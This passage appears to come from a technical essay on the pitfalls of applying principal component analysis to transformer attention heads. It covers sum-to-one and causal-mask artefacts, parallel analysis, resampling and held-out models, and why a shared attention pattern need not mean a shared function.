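Each row of an attention pattern sums to one, so a head can attend more to one token only by attending less to others. If a set of features x₁ to x_p covers all of a head's attention without overlap, the covariances of any feature i with all the features, including itself, sum to zero. Therefore

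Σ Cov(x_i, x_j) = −Var(x_i),

where the sum leaves out j = i. If all the features have the same variance and are related in the same way, the correlation between any two is −1/(p − 1). For three shares, this is −0.5, as in the nine-head example. For 256 distances it is only −0.004, so the effect matters most when a few features hold most of the attention.

First-token attention often makes it matter. Suppose a head gives a share f to the first token and divides the rest between other targets in fixed proportions, so target i receives (1 − f)q_i. If f varies between heads and the proportions don't, then

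Cov(x_i, x_j) = q_i q_j Var(f)

for any two of the other targets. Current-token and previous-token attention then rise and fall together, although neither behaviour affects the other. A component on which both have positive loadings may reflect only how much attention the first token leaves over.

The constraint also limits the later components. In the eight-head example, the second score is 0.71 times the difference between current-token and previous-token attention, and this difference can't exceed 1 − f, the attention not given to the first token. If a head gives the first token 0.9 of its attention, its second score must lie between −0.07 and 0.07, but if it gives the first token 0.1, the score can range from −0.64 to 0.64. On a plot of the first two scores, all possible heads would therefore fill a triangle. First-token heads look more alike on this plot than local heads, even if they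 differ just as much in how they divide their remaining attention.

The causal mask adds a pattern of its own. Consider a head that attends equally to every token it can see, in a text of 256 tokens. The token at position t, counting from 1, gives each visible token a weight of 1/t. The first token is visible from everywhere, so its average over all reading positions is

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/256) / 256 = 0.024,

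or about six times an equal share of 1/256. Only the last token can see itself, so its average is 1/256², or 0.000015. The head seems to prefer early tokens by a factor of more than 1,500, although it has no preference at all.

In a distance profile, the same head seems to prefer nearby tokens. The value falls from 0.024 at distance 0 to 0.0039 at distance 255, because early positions have few tokens to choose from. Centring doesn't fully remove this slope, because its size varies between heads. A head that always attends to the previous token doesn't have it, and heads between the two extremes have some of it. A component can therefore contain the slope merely because some heads spread their attention more widely than others.

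The mask also makes the far end of the profile noisier. In a text of 256 tokens, the value at distance 0 averages 256 weights, the value at distance 200 averages 56, and the value at distance 255 is a single weight. If a researcher standardises the columns, the last few columns get the same variance as the rest. Some later components may then reflect chance variation in a handful of weights at the end of the text.

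### Real behaviours with little variance

A component with a small eigenvalue can still be meaningful. Monahan and colleagues point out that a component can explain little of the variance in a climate system and still matter for how the system evolves. Similarly, attention heads that show a rare behaviour can form a clear component of their own.

In the previous section's last example, 30 of 1,024 heads are induction heads, and each gives an average of 0.09 of its attention to matches. Suppose the three features are the shares of attention on the first token, on matches and on everything else. Apart from induction, first-token attention has a variance of 0.12 across heads, and the induction heads take their 0.09 from the first token. If there is no noise and induction is unrelated to the other variation, the first component is almost exactly the contrast between the first token and everything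 else. The second component explains only about 0.14% of the variance, but every induction head scores about 0.11 higher on it than every other head.

This component identifies the right heads, but its loadings misrepresent how those heads differ from the others. The real change is a shift of attention from the first token to matches, or (−1, 1, 0). Because the second component must be at right angles to the first, its loadings are instead proportional to about (−0.5, 1, −0.5). These loadings make it look as if half of the induction attention comes from the remaining tokens, but all of it comes from the first token.

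North's rule also underestimates the error for such a component. With 1,024 heads, it gives an error of about 4% of the eigenvalue, but it is suited to roughly normally distributed data. Here almost all the variance comes from 30 heads, and the usual sampling error for a behaviour this rare is about 17%. If a comparable model had 25 or 35 such heads, for example, the variance would change by about a sixth.

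Tests of overall performance can also miss these components. Kitouni and colleagues recovered most of their models' accuracy from a few components of the internal activations, but a behaviour that matters for only a few inputs barely affects average accuracy. In a language model, removing a component that carries induction could have little effect on its performance with ordinary text but a large effect with repeated text.

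## How can a reading of a component be tested?

A label such as "current token versus previous token" can fail because the component is noise, because it appears only in one collection of heads, or because another behaviour fits it equally well. No single test detects all three problems, so a researcher needs a sequence of checks.

| Step | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Compare the eigenvalues with those of shuffled data | Labelling noise |
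| Refit PCA on resampled heads and prompts | Labelling an axis whose direction is arbitrary |
| Apply the components to a model left out of the fit | Mistaking one model's quirk for a general pattern |
| Repeat on random tokens and on an untrained model | Mistaking an effect of the causal mask for learned behaviour |
| Predict a direct score for new heads | Fitting the label to heads already seen |

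Researchers in other fields often skip the first step, which is to test whether the PCA as a whole found more structure than chance would produce. Camargo (2022), in *PCAtest*, reviewed 155 articles that used PCA in PeerJ journals in 2021. None ran such a test, and only 26 gave an explicit rule for choosing components. Those that kept enough components to explain a set share of the variance used cut-offs from 63% to 98%.

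### Parallel analysis

Horn (1965), in *A rationale and test for the number of factors in factor analysis*, introduced parallel analysis, which compares the real eigenvalues with those of data that have no correlations. In the version most people use now, a researcher shuffles each column of the table separately. Every feature keeps its values, but they land on random heads. The procedure runs as follows:

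1. Shuffle the columns and compute the eigenvalues, 19 times.
2. Keep the first component if its eigenvalue exceeds the largest first eigenvalue among the 19 shuffles. In pure noise, this happens one time in 20.
3. Compare the second eigenvalue with the second eigenvalues of the shuffles, and so on.
4. Stop at the first component that fails.

Camargo applied a test of this kind to a published study of seven body measurements in 29 ant species. The original researchers had kept two components because both eigenvalues, 3.85 and 1.52, were above 1, a common cutoff for standardised data. The second component did as well in 16% of the shuffled datasets as in the real data, so there was little reason to interpret it.

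For the eight-head example, we can count every possible shuffle. The real first eigenvalue is 0.21, and 20% of shuffles give one at least as large. The 95th percentile of the shuffled first eigenvalues is 0.24, so a researcher using that threshold would keep no components, even though the heads fall into three perfectly distinct types. Horn's original rule used the mean of the artificial eigenvalues. The means are 0.19 for the first component and 0.11 for the second, so this rule keeps both. The two rules disagree because eight heads are too few. With 80 heads in the same proportions, the first component of the shuffled data would almost never explain half the variance, while the real one explains 60%.

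Shuffling also creates impossible heads. A head's attention shares must sum to one, but a shuffled row can receive 0.8 from all three columns, for a total of 2.4. Dobriban (2017), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, proved that parallel analysis finds sufficiently large components, but the proof assumes that shuffling each column separately leaves the distribution of the noise unchanged, which is not true of shares that must sum to one.

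One remedy is to divide each shuffled row by its sum. The table shows the expected eigenvalues for a large collection with the same proportions of heads as the example.

| Data | First component | Second component | Third component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real heads | 0.184 (60%) | 0.123 (40%) | 0 |
| Shuffled | 0.123 (40%) | 0.092 (30%) | 0.092 (30%) |
| Shuffled and rescaled | 0.100 (62%) | 0.062 (38%) | 0 |

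After rescaling, the artificial heads have the same components as the real ones, (1, 1, −2) and (1, −1, 0), with almost the same explained variance. These contrasts therefore follow from how much each share varies and from the sum-to-one rule, so they are not evidence of a special relationship between the behaviours. The real heads' eigenvalues are still nearly twice as large, because every real head concentrates on one token and many artificial heads do not.

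Rescaling the shuffled rows isn't enough if the table also contains features such as entropy, because a row may combine an entropy and shares that no attention pattern could have together. It is safer to build artificial patterns whose rows sum to one and compute all the features from them.

Parallel analysis can miss rare behaviours too. Shuffling a column leaves its variance unchanged, so a component that loads on only one feature can't stand out. A very large component causes a different problem, which Dobriban calls shadowing. Shuffling turns its variance into noise and raises the threshold for every later component. By Dobriban's rough estimate for 1,024 heads and 50 features, a second component could go undetected if it had less than about 4% of the first one's variance. The induction component in the previous section had about 0.14% of the total variance.

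Dobriban and Owen (2017), in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, propose subtracting each accepted component before testing the next. In their simulations, this was better at preventing large components from hiding smaller ones (shadowing), but the number of components kept varied more, so they also raised the threshold for accepting a component. On human genetic data, they judged that only the version with the raised threshold avoided keeping too many components. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) still describes existing versions of parallel analysis as sensitive to large signals. In attention heads, first-token attention is the component most likely to hide others.

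### Resampling heads and prompts

A component can pass parallel analysis and still have an unstable direction if its eigenvalue is close to a neighbouring component's. Björklund (2019), in *Be careful with your principal components*, warns that scores on such components have very large standard errors. He also finds that adding observations makes components more robust, but adding features does not.

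To estimate this instability, a researcher can draw heads at random with replacement, refit the PCA, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. Heads in one layer often resemble each other, so drawing whole layers is better. Prompts need to be resampled separately, with the same drawn prompts used for every head. As Camargo notes, resampling whole rows preserves the correlations, so it can't show what PCA would return without them. Parallel analysis is still needed for that.

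Components can swap places or mix between fits, so it is better to compare the spaces that the retained components span, using principal angles. Let the columns of matrices A and B hold the loadings of the k retained components from each of two fits. The singular values of AᵀB are the cosines of the principal angles, and if all the angles are zero, the two spaces are identical.

In the example with three heads of each kind, removing a current-token head makes the first component (0, 1, −1), and removing a first-token head makes it (1, −1, 0). These directions are 60° apart, but both fits span the same two-dimensional space, so both principal angles are zero. Three shares that sum to one can vary in only two dimensions, so this agreement isn't evidence of stability.

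For random k-dimensional subspaces of a space with p features, the average squared cosine is k/p. The agreement expected by chance is therefore 0.375 for three components from eight features, but only 0.012 for three from 256. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces* (2026) compares the weights of heads in GPT-2 small using a closely related measure, the projection kernel, which sums the squared cosines.

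Resampling prompts also guards against false separation between heads in plots of individual patterns. This can arise when PCA is fitted to each head's average pattern and every pattern is then plotted on those components. Biologists call this between-groups PCA, and Bookstein (2019) warns in *Pathologies of Between-Groups Principal Components Analysis in Geometric Morphometrics* that it fails badly when features far outnumber specimens. Suppose two heads have 100 patterns each, and all 32,896 cells of the flattened patterns are independent noise from the same distribution. The averages differ slightly in every cell by chance, and the component through them adds up all these differences, so the two sets of patterns lie about 26 standard deviations apart along it. The separation disappears on new prompts. Fitting the components on half of the prompts and plotting the other half avoids the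 problem.

### The dispute over group sizes

Resampling from one collection roughly preserves its mix of heads, so it can't show how the components would change with a different mix. *Principal Component Analyses (PCA)-based findings in population genetic studies are highly biased* (Elhaik, 2022) bases its critique on the sensitivity of PCA to sample composition. It treats colours as populations, with red at (1, 0, 0), green at (0, 1, 0), blue at (0, 0, 1) and black at (0, 0, 0). With equal numbers of each, black appears in the middle of the plot. By changing only the numbers, Elhaik made black appear closest to blue, red or green, and did something similar with human populations. The paper concludes that at least 32,000 genetic studies need reevaluation.

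The best-known remedy, taking more nearly equal numbers from each population, predates the critique. McVean (2009) recommended it in *A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis*, where he showed why uneven samples distort the map. Elhaik replies that this works only when the populations are also arranged symmetrically. Taleb, Zalloua and colleagues (2023), in *Informational Rescaling of PCA Maps with Application to Genetic Distance*, regard uneven samples and cherry-picking as standard statistical problems that more rigorous checks can fix, although they separately object to distances on PCA maps.

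*Response to Elhaik (PMID 36038559)*, a short GitHub reply by dshriner, reworks Elhaik's colour example and separates PCA's rotation of the data from the later decision to drop components. Black is exactly 1 away from each other colour, but the distance on Elhaik's two-component plot is 0.82. The third component adds a difference of 0.58, which restores the full distance, since √(0.82² + 0.58²) ≈ 1. So the rotation preserves the distances, whatever the group sizes, and the distortion comes from plotting only two components.

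This answers the complaint about distances but not the one about labels, since the mix of heads still affects which contrast comes first. A researcher can refit the components with equal numbers of each known type of head and check whether the contrast still appears, but this requires knowing the types in advance.

The journal eLife has since retracted a related article by Mohseni and Elhaik on PCA in physical anthropology, because Elhaik could not verify its findings and no longer supported it (Behrens 2025, *Retraction*). Mohseni disagreed with the retraction, which doesn't concern the 2022 paper.

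### Holding out whole models

Fitting PCA on half of a model's heads and testing it on the other half is too easy a test, because the heads share training data, an architecture and a position encoding, and each layer takes the output of earlier layers as input. In the DINOv2 vision models, Książek and colleagues found that the heads of the first two layers have high scores on both components, while most heads of layers 9 to 11 cluster in another corner of the plot. Evolutionary biologists face a similar problem with related species, and *Comparative analysis of principal components can be misleading* (Uyeda, Caetano and Pennell, 2015) examines how it affects PCA.

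It is better to leave out a whole model, and preferably its whole family, since models of different sizes from one developer often share data and design. The researcher fits PCA on the remaining models and applies the same scaling and loadings to the new heads. If S is the covariance matrix of the new heads and A holds the k old components, a useful measure is

trace(AᵀSA) / (λ₁ + … + λ_k),

where the λs are the largest eigenvalues of S. The result is 1 if the old components capture as much variance as the new model's own.

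Suppose the components were fitted to the eight-head example, and the new model has four current-token heads and two of each other kind. The old first component explains 45% of the variance in the new model, while the new model's own first component explains 60%, so the measure is 0.75. With two components, it is 1. The drop for one component reflects only the different mix of heads, and the label "first token versus the rest" still describes the new heads correctly. *Motifs in Attention Patterns of Large Language Models* collects patterns from several models, so its pipeline would suit this test. For a claim about language models in general, the sample size is closer to the number of independent model families than to the number of heads.

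### Random tokens and untrained models

A researcher can test a reading of a component by running the trained model on random tokens. A component based on position should keep its loadings and rank the heads in much the same order, while one that depends on words should weaken. A suspected induction component should vanish if the random tokens contain no repeats, then return when the researcher adds a second copy of the sequence.

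Running PCA on an untrained model tests whether a component depends on learning. The model's weights are random, and if its raw scores are close to zero, each token spreads its attention almost evenly over the tokens it can see. PCA can still find structure in these patterns. In a 256-token text, for example, the raw scores might differ from zero only by small, independent random amounts. The second token can attend only to itself and to the first token, which is also its previous token, so any increase in its current-token attention lowers its previous-token and first-token attention by the same amount.

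The earliest rows have the fewest tokens to share the weight, so they account for most of the chance differences between heads. Across heads, the share of attention on the current token then has a correlation of −0.46 with both the share on the previous token and the share on the first token. After the shares are standardised, the first component has loadings of −0.68 for the current token and 0.52 for each of the other two, and it explains 57% of the variance. A researcher could easily label it "current token versus previous and first", although the model has learned nothing.

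The unstandardised variances show the problem. If the raw scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation of current-token attention across the untrained heads is about 0.0003, compared with 0.32 in the eight-head example. Leaving out the first 16 rows also helps, because the first component's share then falls to 34%. Raw scores in a real untrained network aren't independent, because the same word produces the same initial vector wherever it appears, so a researcher should run the network itself rather than rely on this calculation.

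### Predicting new heads

A researcher who tries many labels will eventually find one that fits. Comparing five components with ten direct scores gives 50 correlations, and about 2.5 of them would pass a 5% threshold by chance. William Amos of the University of Cambridge, quoted in Technology Networks' *Flaws in Popular Genetic Method Identified*, similarly says that running PCA several times tempts researchers to choose the output with the best story.

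A researcher can test a reading by writing down three things before looking at new heads: the label, a prediction for a direct score that the PCA did not use, and a result that would count against the label. For example, a component fitted on other models might appear to contrast short with long reach. *contextual attention heads in the first layer of gpt 2* identifies heads 3, 4 and 7 as the ones that attend mainly to the last five tokens. If the label is right, these three should have the most extreme scores at the short-reach end among the layer's 12 heads. A random order would put them there one time in 220. The researcher has to use the loadings to decide in advance which end means short reach, because accepting either end doubles the probability of a chance match.

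Existing classifications of heads are an imperfect standard for testing a reading of a component. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) assigns heads in a small model to groups by checking individual tokens for induction, matching brackets and memorised sequences. By the end of training, these categories explain almost all the tokens examined, but some were explained only after further manual inspection, and the paper acknowledges that another pattern could account for the rest.

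Closeness on a plot also needs an outside check. The title of a paper by Raskin and colleagues, announced by Bryn Mawr College (2026), states that PCA fails to recover the family tree of hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives. Researchers in that field commonly treat closeness on the components as a sign of kinship. Similar scores likewise don't show that two attention heads do the same job. Testing that requires intervening on the heads.

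### When another method is better

PCA suits a first overview of how heads vary. Other methods answer more specific questions.

| Method | Best suited to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Direct score | A behaviour that is already known | Finds nothing unexpected |
| Varimax rotation | Making retained components easier to label | Result depends on how many components one keeps |
| Sparse PCA | Components that involve only a few features | May drop small but real loadings |
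| Non-negative matrix factorisation | Behaviours that add together | Often has several equally good solutions |
| Archetypal analysis | Heads that mix a few extreme types | An unusual head can become a type |
| Clustering | Separate groups of heads | Cuts gradual variation into groups |

Varimax rotates the retained components so that each has a few large loadings and many small ones. It doesn't help with the eight heads if the loadings have unit length. Every direction in their plane has loadings that sum to zero and squares that sum to one, so the fourth powers always sum to ½. Varimax chooses a rotation by comparing those fourth powers, so every rotation scores the same.

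Archetypal analysis does better here. It finds a chosen number of archetypes, each a weighted average of real heads, and describes every head as a weighted average of the archetypes. The weights in each average are at least zero and sum to one. With three archetypes, it recovers the three kinds of heads exactly. The last two rows of the table are the mixed heads from an earlier section.

| Head | PCA scores | Weights on current, previous and first archetypes |
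|---|---|---|
| Current-token | 0.43, 0.49 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Previous-token | 0.43, −0.49 | 0, 1, 0 |
| First-token | −0.43, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Current and previous | 0.43, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Previous and first | 0, −0.25 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |

PCA and archetypal analysis both represent every head exactly, but the archetypal weights can be interpreted without a table of loadings. These weights also stay the same if the collection changes to four current-token heads and two first-token heads, whereas PCA's first component changes. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which rebuilds each head from parts with no negative entries, could return either the same three types or pure attention to each token, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and both results would reproduce the data equally well.

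The number of archetypes matters, however. With two instead of three, the best solution has one archetype at (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), which matches the first-token heads, and the other at (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). None of the eight heads shows the second pattern, an even mixture of current-token and previous-token attention.

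## Does a shared attention pattern mean a shared function?

Suppose PCA places two heads at the same point, and the components have passed all the tests in the previous section. To conclude that the heads do the same job, a researcher needs four claims:

1. Heads with the same scores have the same attention patterns.
2. Heads with the same patterns read from the same positions.
3. Heads that read from the same positions move the same information.
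4. Heads that move the same information have the same effect on the model's output.

How well scores determine patterns depends on the embedding and on how many components the researcher keeps. Two heads with equal patterns on the same text attend to the same positions by definition. The last two claims can fail even when the patterns match exactly.

### Same positions, different information

A head's attention pattern determines only how much weight each token gets in the head's output, and the OV circuit determines what each token contributes. Suppose three heads all give 0.9 of their attention to the previous token and 0.1 to the current one. The residual stream has two entries per token, one for the word and one for its position. They are (1, 0.4) at the previous token and (0, 0.5) at the current one.

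| Head | What its OV circuit passes on | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A | The word entry | (0.9, 0) |
| B | The position entry | (0, 0.41) |
| C | The word entry with its sign reversed | (−0.9, 0) |

Any embedding built only from attention weights gives these heads the same vector, even though B passes on nothing about the word and C cancels what A writes.

GPT-2 small has a real pair of heads like A and B. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, describe head 0 in layer 1 as a previous-token head that supplies induction heads with information about that token. Head 2 in the same layer also usually attends to the previous token, but it mainly moves information about that token's absolute position in the text. For this head and four others like it, 90% to 99% of the variation in output between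 occurrences of the same word lies in the directions GPT-2 uses to represent position.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) examines several heads involved in previous-token behaviour in another model. These heads read mostly different information from the residual stream and write largely to different parts of it. The paper calls these effects weak, so they are better evidence against assuming a shared function than for any specific account of how the heads' functions differ.

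The OV circuit can also transform a token instead of copying it. Successor heads, which *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* lists among the known types, map a number or a day of the week to the next one. A successor head and a copying head could both attend to "Monday", but the successor head would promote "Tuesday" and the copying head "Monday". Some heads suppress a token that their attention pattern might suggest they promote. *Structural Inference* cites earlier work on anti-induction heads, which suppress the continuation of a repeated sequence, and on negative name movers, which make the model less likely to repeat an earlier name.

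*Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls the OV circuit the opaque half of a head. A researcher can plot an attention pattern and read it directly, but the entries of a value vector may not correspond to anything a person could name.

Heads that attend to the first token are especially hard to tell apart by their patterns. If one such head gives the first token 0.95 of its attention and another gives it 0.90, they lie close together on any map of patterns. But if the first token's value vector is close to zero, their outputs come from the remaining 0.05 and 0.10, so the second head's output can be twice as large. The remaining attention may also go to unrelated tokens in the two heads. In the models examined by *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), such heads make up 35% to 63% of the total and are often the largest group on the map.

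### Information left by an earlier head

Knowing which word a head attends to may not reveal what it reads there, because earlier heads may have added information at that position. Luger and colleagues found an example in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic language model, using their tool HeadVis. One middle-layer head attends mostly between places and people, but the pairs often don't belong together. From "Madrid" it attends to "Messi" rather than "Modrić", although only Modrić played for Real Madrid.

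The researchers call this behaviour same-set suppression. To test it, they generated 185 sentences that name five cities and state that all of them are in a certain country, although one is actually in another country. In 98% of the sentences, the head attends more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four. A head with no preference among the five would do so about 20% of the time.

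The head's query and key weights produce this result. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head turns the country into a query and the cities into keys, the average is −0.47 for the country's own cities and 0.01 for cities elsewhere. A negative similarity lowers the raw attention score, so the head attends less to the country's own cities.

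The head's behaviour was much harder to recognise on ordinary text. In one passage, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in "we've had a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87, although "a" has no obvious connection to any country. The passage describes a trip to Zambia and mentions Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit. An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso" and written information about Zambia at the position of "a", and the later head was responding to that information.

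When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, and with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, it was 0.10. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27, higher than for Zambia but well below the original value, so a mismatch between countries doesn't fully explain the attention. The researchers also found many examples in ordinary text that did not clearly fit same-set suppression, which they regard as only part of what the head does.

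A distance profile would record the attention from "Ivory" to "a" as a weight at a certain distance. Handcrafted features could also show that the head focused on one token, but no feature of the pattern would show that the head was comparing countries.

Heads can also have different patterns and a similar function. Luger and colleagues describe a head that performs a looser form of induction on poetry. From "gleam" it attends to the line break after "dream", because the two words share a vowel sound, and then promotes another line break. Its OV circuit copies as an ordinary induction head's does, and only the rule for choosing which token to attend to differs. The standard induction score can miss this head because it counts exact repeats.

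### Heads with several functions

Inferring a head's function from its attention pattern also depends on the head having only one function. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) estimated that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small are polysemantic, meaning that they have several unrelated roles.

They trained a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of each attention layer. This type of network rewrites a vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Ideally, each direction, or feature, represents one concept. To find out which heads write a feature, the researchers split its direction into one piece per head. The share of head k in feature i is

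‖d(i, k)‖ / Σ ‖d(i, j)‖,

where d(i, k) is the head's piece and the sum runs over all heads j in the layer. Krzyzanowski then inspected the ten features with the highest shares for each of the 144 heads. For only 14 heads were all ten closely related, which leaves about 90% with at least two apparent tasks.

This estimate is rough because it depends on a person's judgement of which features belong together, and because ten features may give a poor picture of a head. The researchers confirmed one case without the autoencoder by removing each head of layer 10 in turn. Removing head 2 raised the loss most, both when the model had to repeat a digit from earlier in the text and when it had to complete a web address.

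Whether a head has one function or several also depends on how generally one describes what it does. Luger and colleagues studied a head that finds the answer to multiple-choice questions and also works in sentiment classification and dialogue. Different features activate in each case, but the head always attends to content that the model has marked as relevant and copies it. The researchers' best guess is that this is a single function, although they lack a description of it precise enough to test.

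Later work suggests that a single head may not be the right unit to study. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) breaks attention layers down into smaller learned units, each with its own rule for where to attend and what to move. About 25% of these units were spread over several heads. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports that some heads attended to several relations between words, and that strengthening some heads' attention to several relations improved translation. One head in EuroLLM 1.7B attended strongly to a relation in two kinds of test, but modifying that attention did not change accuracy.

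Two heads may also share a function under some conditions and not others. Layer 5 of GPT-2 small contains two induction heads, heads 1 and 5. Kissane and colleagues found that head 5 has an induction score of about 0.7 even when only one token matches the earlier text. Head 1 scores below 0.3 in that case, but over 0.7 when two or more tokens match. They then took real examples of longer matches and replaced a token so that the match was only one token long. Head 1's induction score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5's was still 0.43.

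The usual test for induction, a random sequence followed by a copy of itself, can hide this difference. Nearly every token in the second copy follows a long match, so both heads score highly. PCA on such texts could place the two heads close together, while PCA on texts with short repeats would separate them.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers had already debated a related question, whether the tokens a model attends to explain its predictions. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews this debate. Jain and Wallace (2019) found that very different attention weights could produce identical predictions. Serrano and Smith (2019) compared attention with importance measured from gradients, which show how sensitive a prediction is to each token. The two measures agreed only weakly, and removing tokens with high attention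 often changed little.

According to Kadem and Zheng, Wiegreffe and Pinter replied by distinguishing plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to people and faithful if it describes what the model uses. In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg made faithfulness testable. Under their criteria, removing the parts that an explanation identifies as important should harm performance, and removing the others should not.

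The dispute was mainly about tokens and predictions, but the same distinction applies to heads. The label "previous-token head" faithfully describes where a head attends, but it is only a plausible guess about what the head contributes. Testing that guess requires changing or removing the head.

Removing one head at a time can be misleading, however. If two heads do the same job, the model may need only one of them, so both look unimportant until a researcher removes them together. The rest of the network may also compensate for a missing head, or behave oddly because the removal produces activations unlike those in training.

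*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) compares pattern and function more directly. The researchers classified heads by their attention at the end of training, then removed whole groups at earlier checkpoints and compared the damage with that caused by removing matched control heads. In OLMo 1B after 1,000 training steps, the heads that would become first-token heads did not yet favour the first token, and their preference for it was 50 times below the classification threshold. Removing them still lowered accuracy by 6.1 standard deviations more than removing the controls.

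The opposite happened with previous-token heads in Pythia, another family of models. After 512 steps, they already had their characteristic pattern, but the test found no corresponding function. If patterns were just a less sensitive measure of function, they would appear only after the function did. The paper concludes that pattern and function are distinct properties. However, the OLMo result does not show what the heads were doing at step 1,000, and they may have served a different function then than they did later.

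### What patterns can predict

Attention patterns contain some information about how well a model is working. Katzy and colleagues sorted each head's patterns into clusters with AP-MAE, their learned encoder, then used the cluster labels to predict whether a code completion was correct. For each completion, a set of decision trees received one label per head, for a total of 720 to 1,920 depending on the model. Half of the completions were correct, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

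The attention patterns predicted the model's errors with 55% to 70% accuracy. The best result, just over 70%, was for predicting the end of a line in the 15B model. Accuracy for identifiers, true-or-false values and text strings was only 55% to 60%, about the same as for randomly chosen spans of code. The model's own success rate on a task did not determine how accurate these predictions were.

A pattern could predict an error without contributing to it. For example, unusual code might both change the attention patterns and make the right completion harder to find. To test whether the heads contributed to errors, Katzy and colleagues set the outputs of selected heads to zero. They ranked the heads by SHAP values, which estimate how much each head's label pushed the classifier towards "correct" or "incorrect". In each setting, they tested 1,000 completions the model had originally got right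 and 1,000 it had got wrong.

Removing a few of the highest- or lowest-ranked heads increased the number of correct completions. On line endings, the 15B model had a net gain of up to 271 correct completions out of 2,000, or 13.6%. On text strings, the largest gain was 112, in the 3B model. But when the researchers removed too many of the selected heads, every completion was wrong. In the 3B model, this happened on text strings after they removed 200 heads from the "correct" end of the ranking or 100 from the "incorrect" end. On line endings, it took 400 or 200. Removing random heads, or heads that the classifier hardly used, caused a more gradual decline.

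The clusters therefore helped to identify heads that matter, but not to tell whether a head helps or harms, since removing heads from either end of the ranking could improve the results. Katzy and colleagues suggest that several circuits compete to produce a completion and that removing a few heads settles the competition, but they say this needs more research. They describe AP-MAE as a way to find heads worth studying, not as an explanation of how those heads work.

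The gain of 13.6% also depends on the mix of correct and wrong completions. Suppose removing the heads fixes 300 of the 1,000 wrong completions and breaks 29 of the 1,000 correct ones, for a net gain of 271 out of 2,000. If a model is normally right 80% of the time, the same rates would fix 60 completions in every 1,000 and break about 23, raising accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points.

### Heads that follow word statistics

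Adler and colleagues separate a head's typical behaviour from what it does in a particular text. For every pair of common tokens, they measure the head's average attention from one to the other when both are present. They also average the value that each token supplies. These averages let them predict the head's output on any text without knowing the word order. They call this prediction a mean field, a term from physics for replacing many individual interactions with their average.

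Let s be the token doing the attending, and W(s, u) the average attention that it gives token u. If each token appears only once in the text, the predicted attention to u is

Â(u) = W(s, u) / Σ W(s, r),

where the sum runs over all tokens r that s can see. The predicted output is the sum of Â(u)μ(u), where μ(u) is the average value of token u. If A(u) and v(u) are the real attention and value, the real output differs from the prediction by

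Σ [A(u) − Â(u)] v(u) + Σ Â(u) [v(u) − μ(u)].

The first sum measures unusual attention and the second measures unusual values. Suppose a head can see only "bank" and "the", and its average attention to them is 0.6 and 0.2. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives predicted weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the head attends exactly as predicted, the first sum is zero. But if earlier layers have encoded that this "bank" is beside a river, the word's value may differ from its average by some vector d. The head's output then differs from the prediction by 0.75d, which a PCA of attention patterns can't detect.

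The researchers ranked the 144 heads of GPT-2 small by how far each head's output departs from the prediction. The table shows some of the heads with known roles, identified by layer and head number.

| Heads | Role | Place in the ranking | Main source of the departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 1.3, 1.8, 1.10, 2.7 | Move absolute position | 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 | Varies |
| 5.5, 6.9, 7.10 | Induction | 9, 15 and 17 | Attention, about 60% |
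| 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Name movers | 11, 12 and 18 | Values, 54% to 68% |
| 0.7, 1.0, 2.3, 2.5 | Previous-token | Near the bottom | Small overall |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.10, 3.0 | Duplicate-token | Near the bottom | Small overall |

Name movers copy a name from earlier in the text. In an example from Kissane and colleagues, John and Mary go to a store, and the sentence stops just before naming the person John gives milk to. Name movers promote "Mary". More than half of what makes these heads distinctive comes from unusual values, so their attention patterns reflect less of it than induction heads' patterns do. Duplicate-token heads attend to earlier copies of the current token, so their patterns are easy to predict from the tokens alone.

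Previous-token heads rank low because the ranking averages a head's output over many texts before comparing it with the prediction from word statistics. In a single text, word statistics predict these heads' attention badly, because the prediction spreads over many words while the head attends to just one. Over many texts, the errors largely cancel, because a previous-token head's average output reflects which words tend to come before which.

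Heads that rank low can still be important. Previous-token heads near the bottom of the ranking supply information to induction heads near the top, and duplicate-token heads do the same for name movers. Adler and colleagues suggest that such circuits need a first stage that applies the same rule everywhere and a second stage that uses the results in a way that depends on the text. If so, a head's rank reflects its stage in a circuit more than its importance.

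The departure from the prediction matters for the model's performance. Replacing the output of every attention head in GPT-2 small with the prediction raised the loss by 2.36 on ordinary text and by 9.19 on prompts that require induction. In Pythia models of three sizes, the same replacement had almost no effect during about the first 100 training steps, although the loss was already falling fast. The effect rose sharply around the time induction heads formed.

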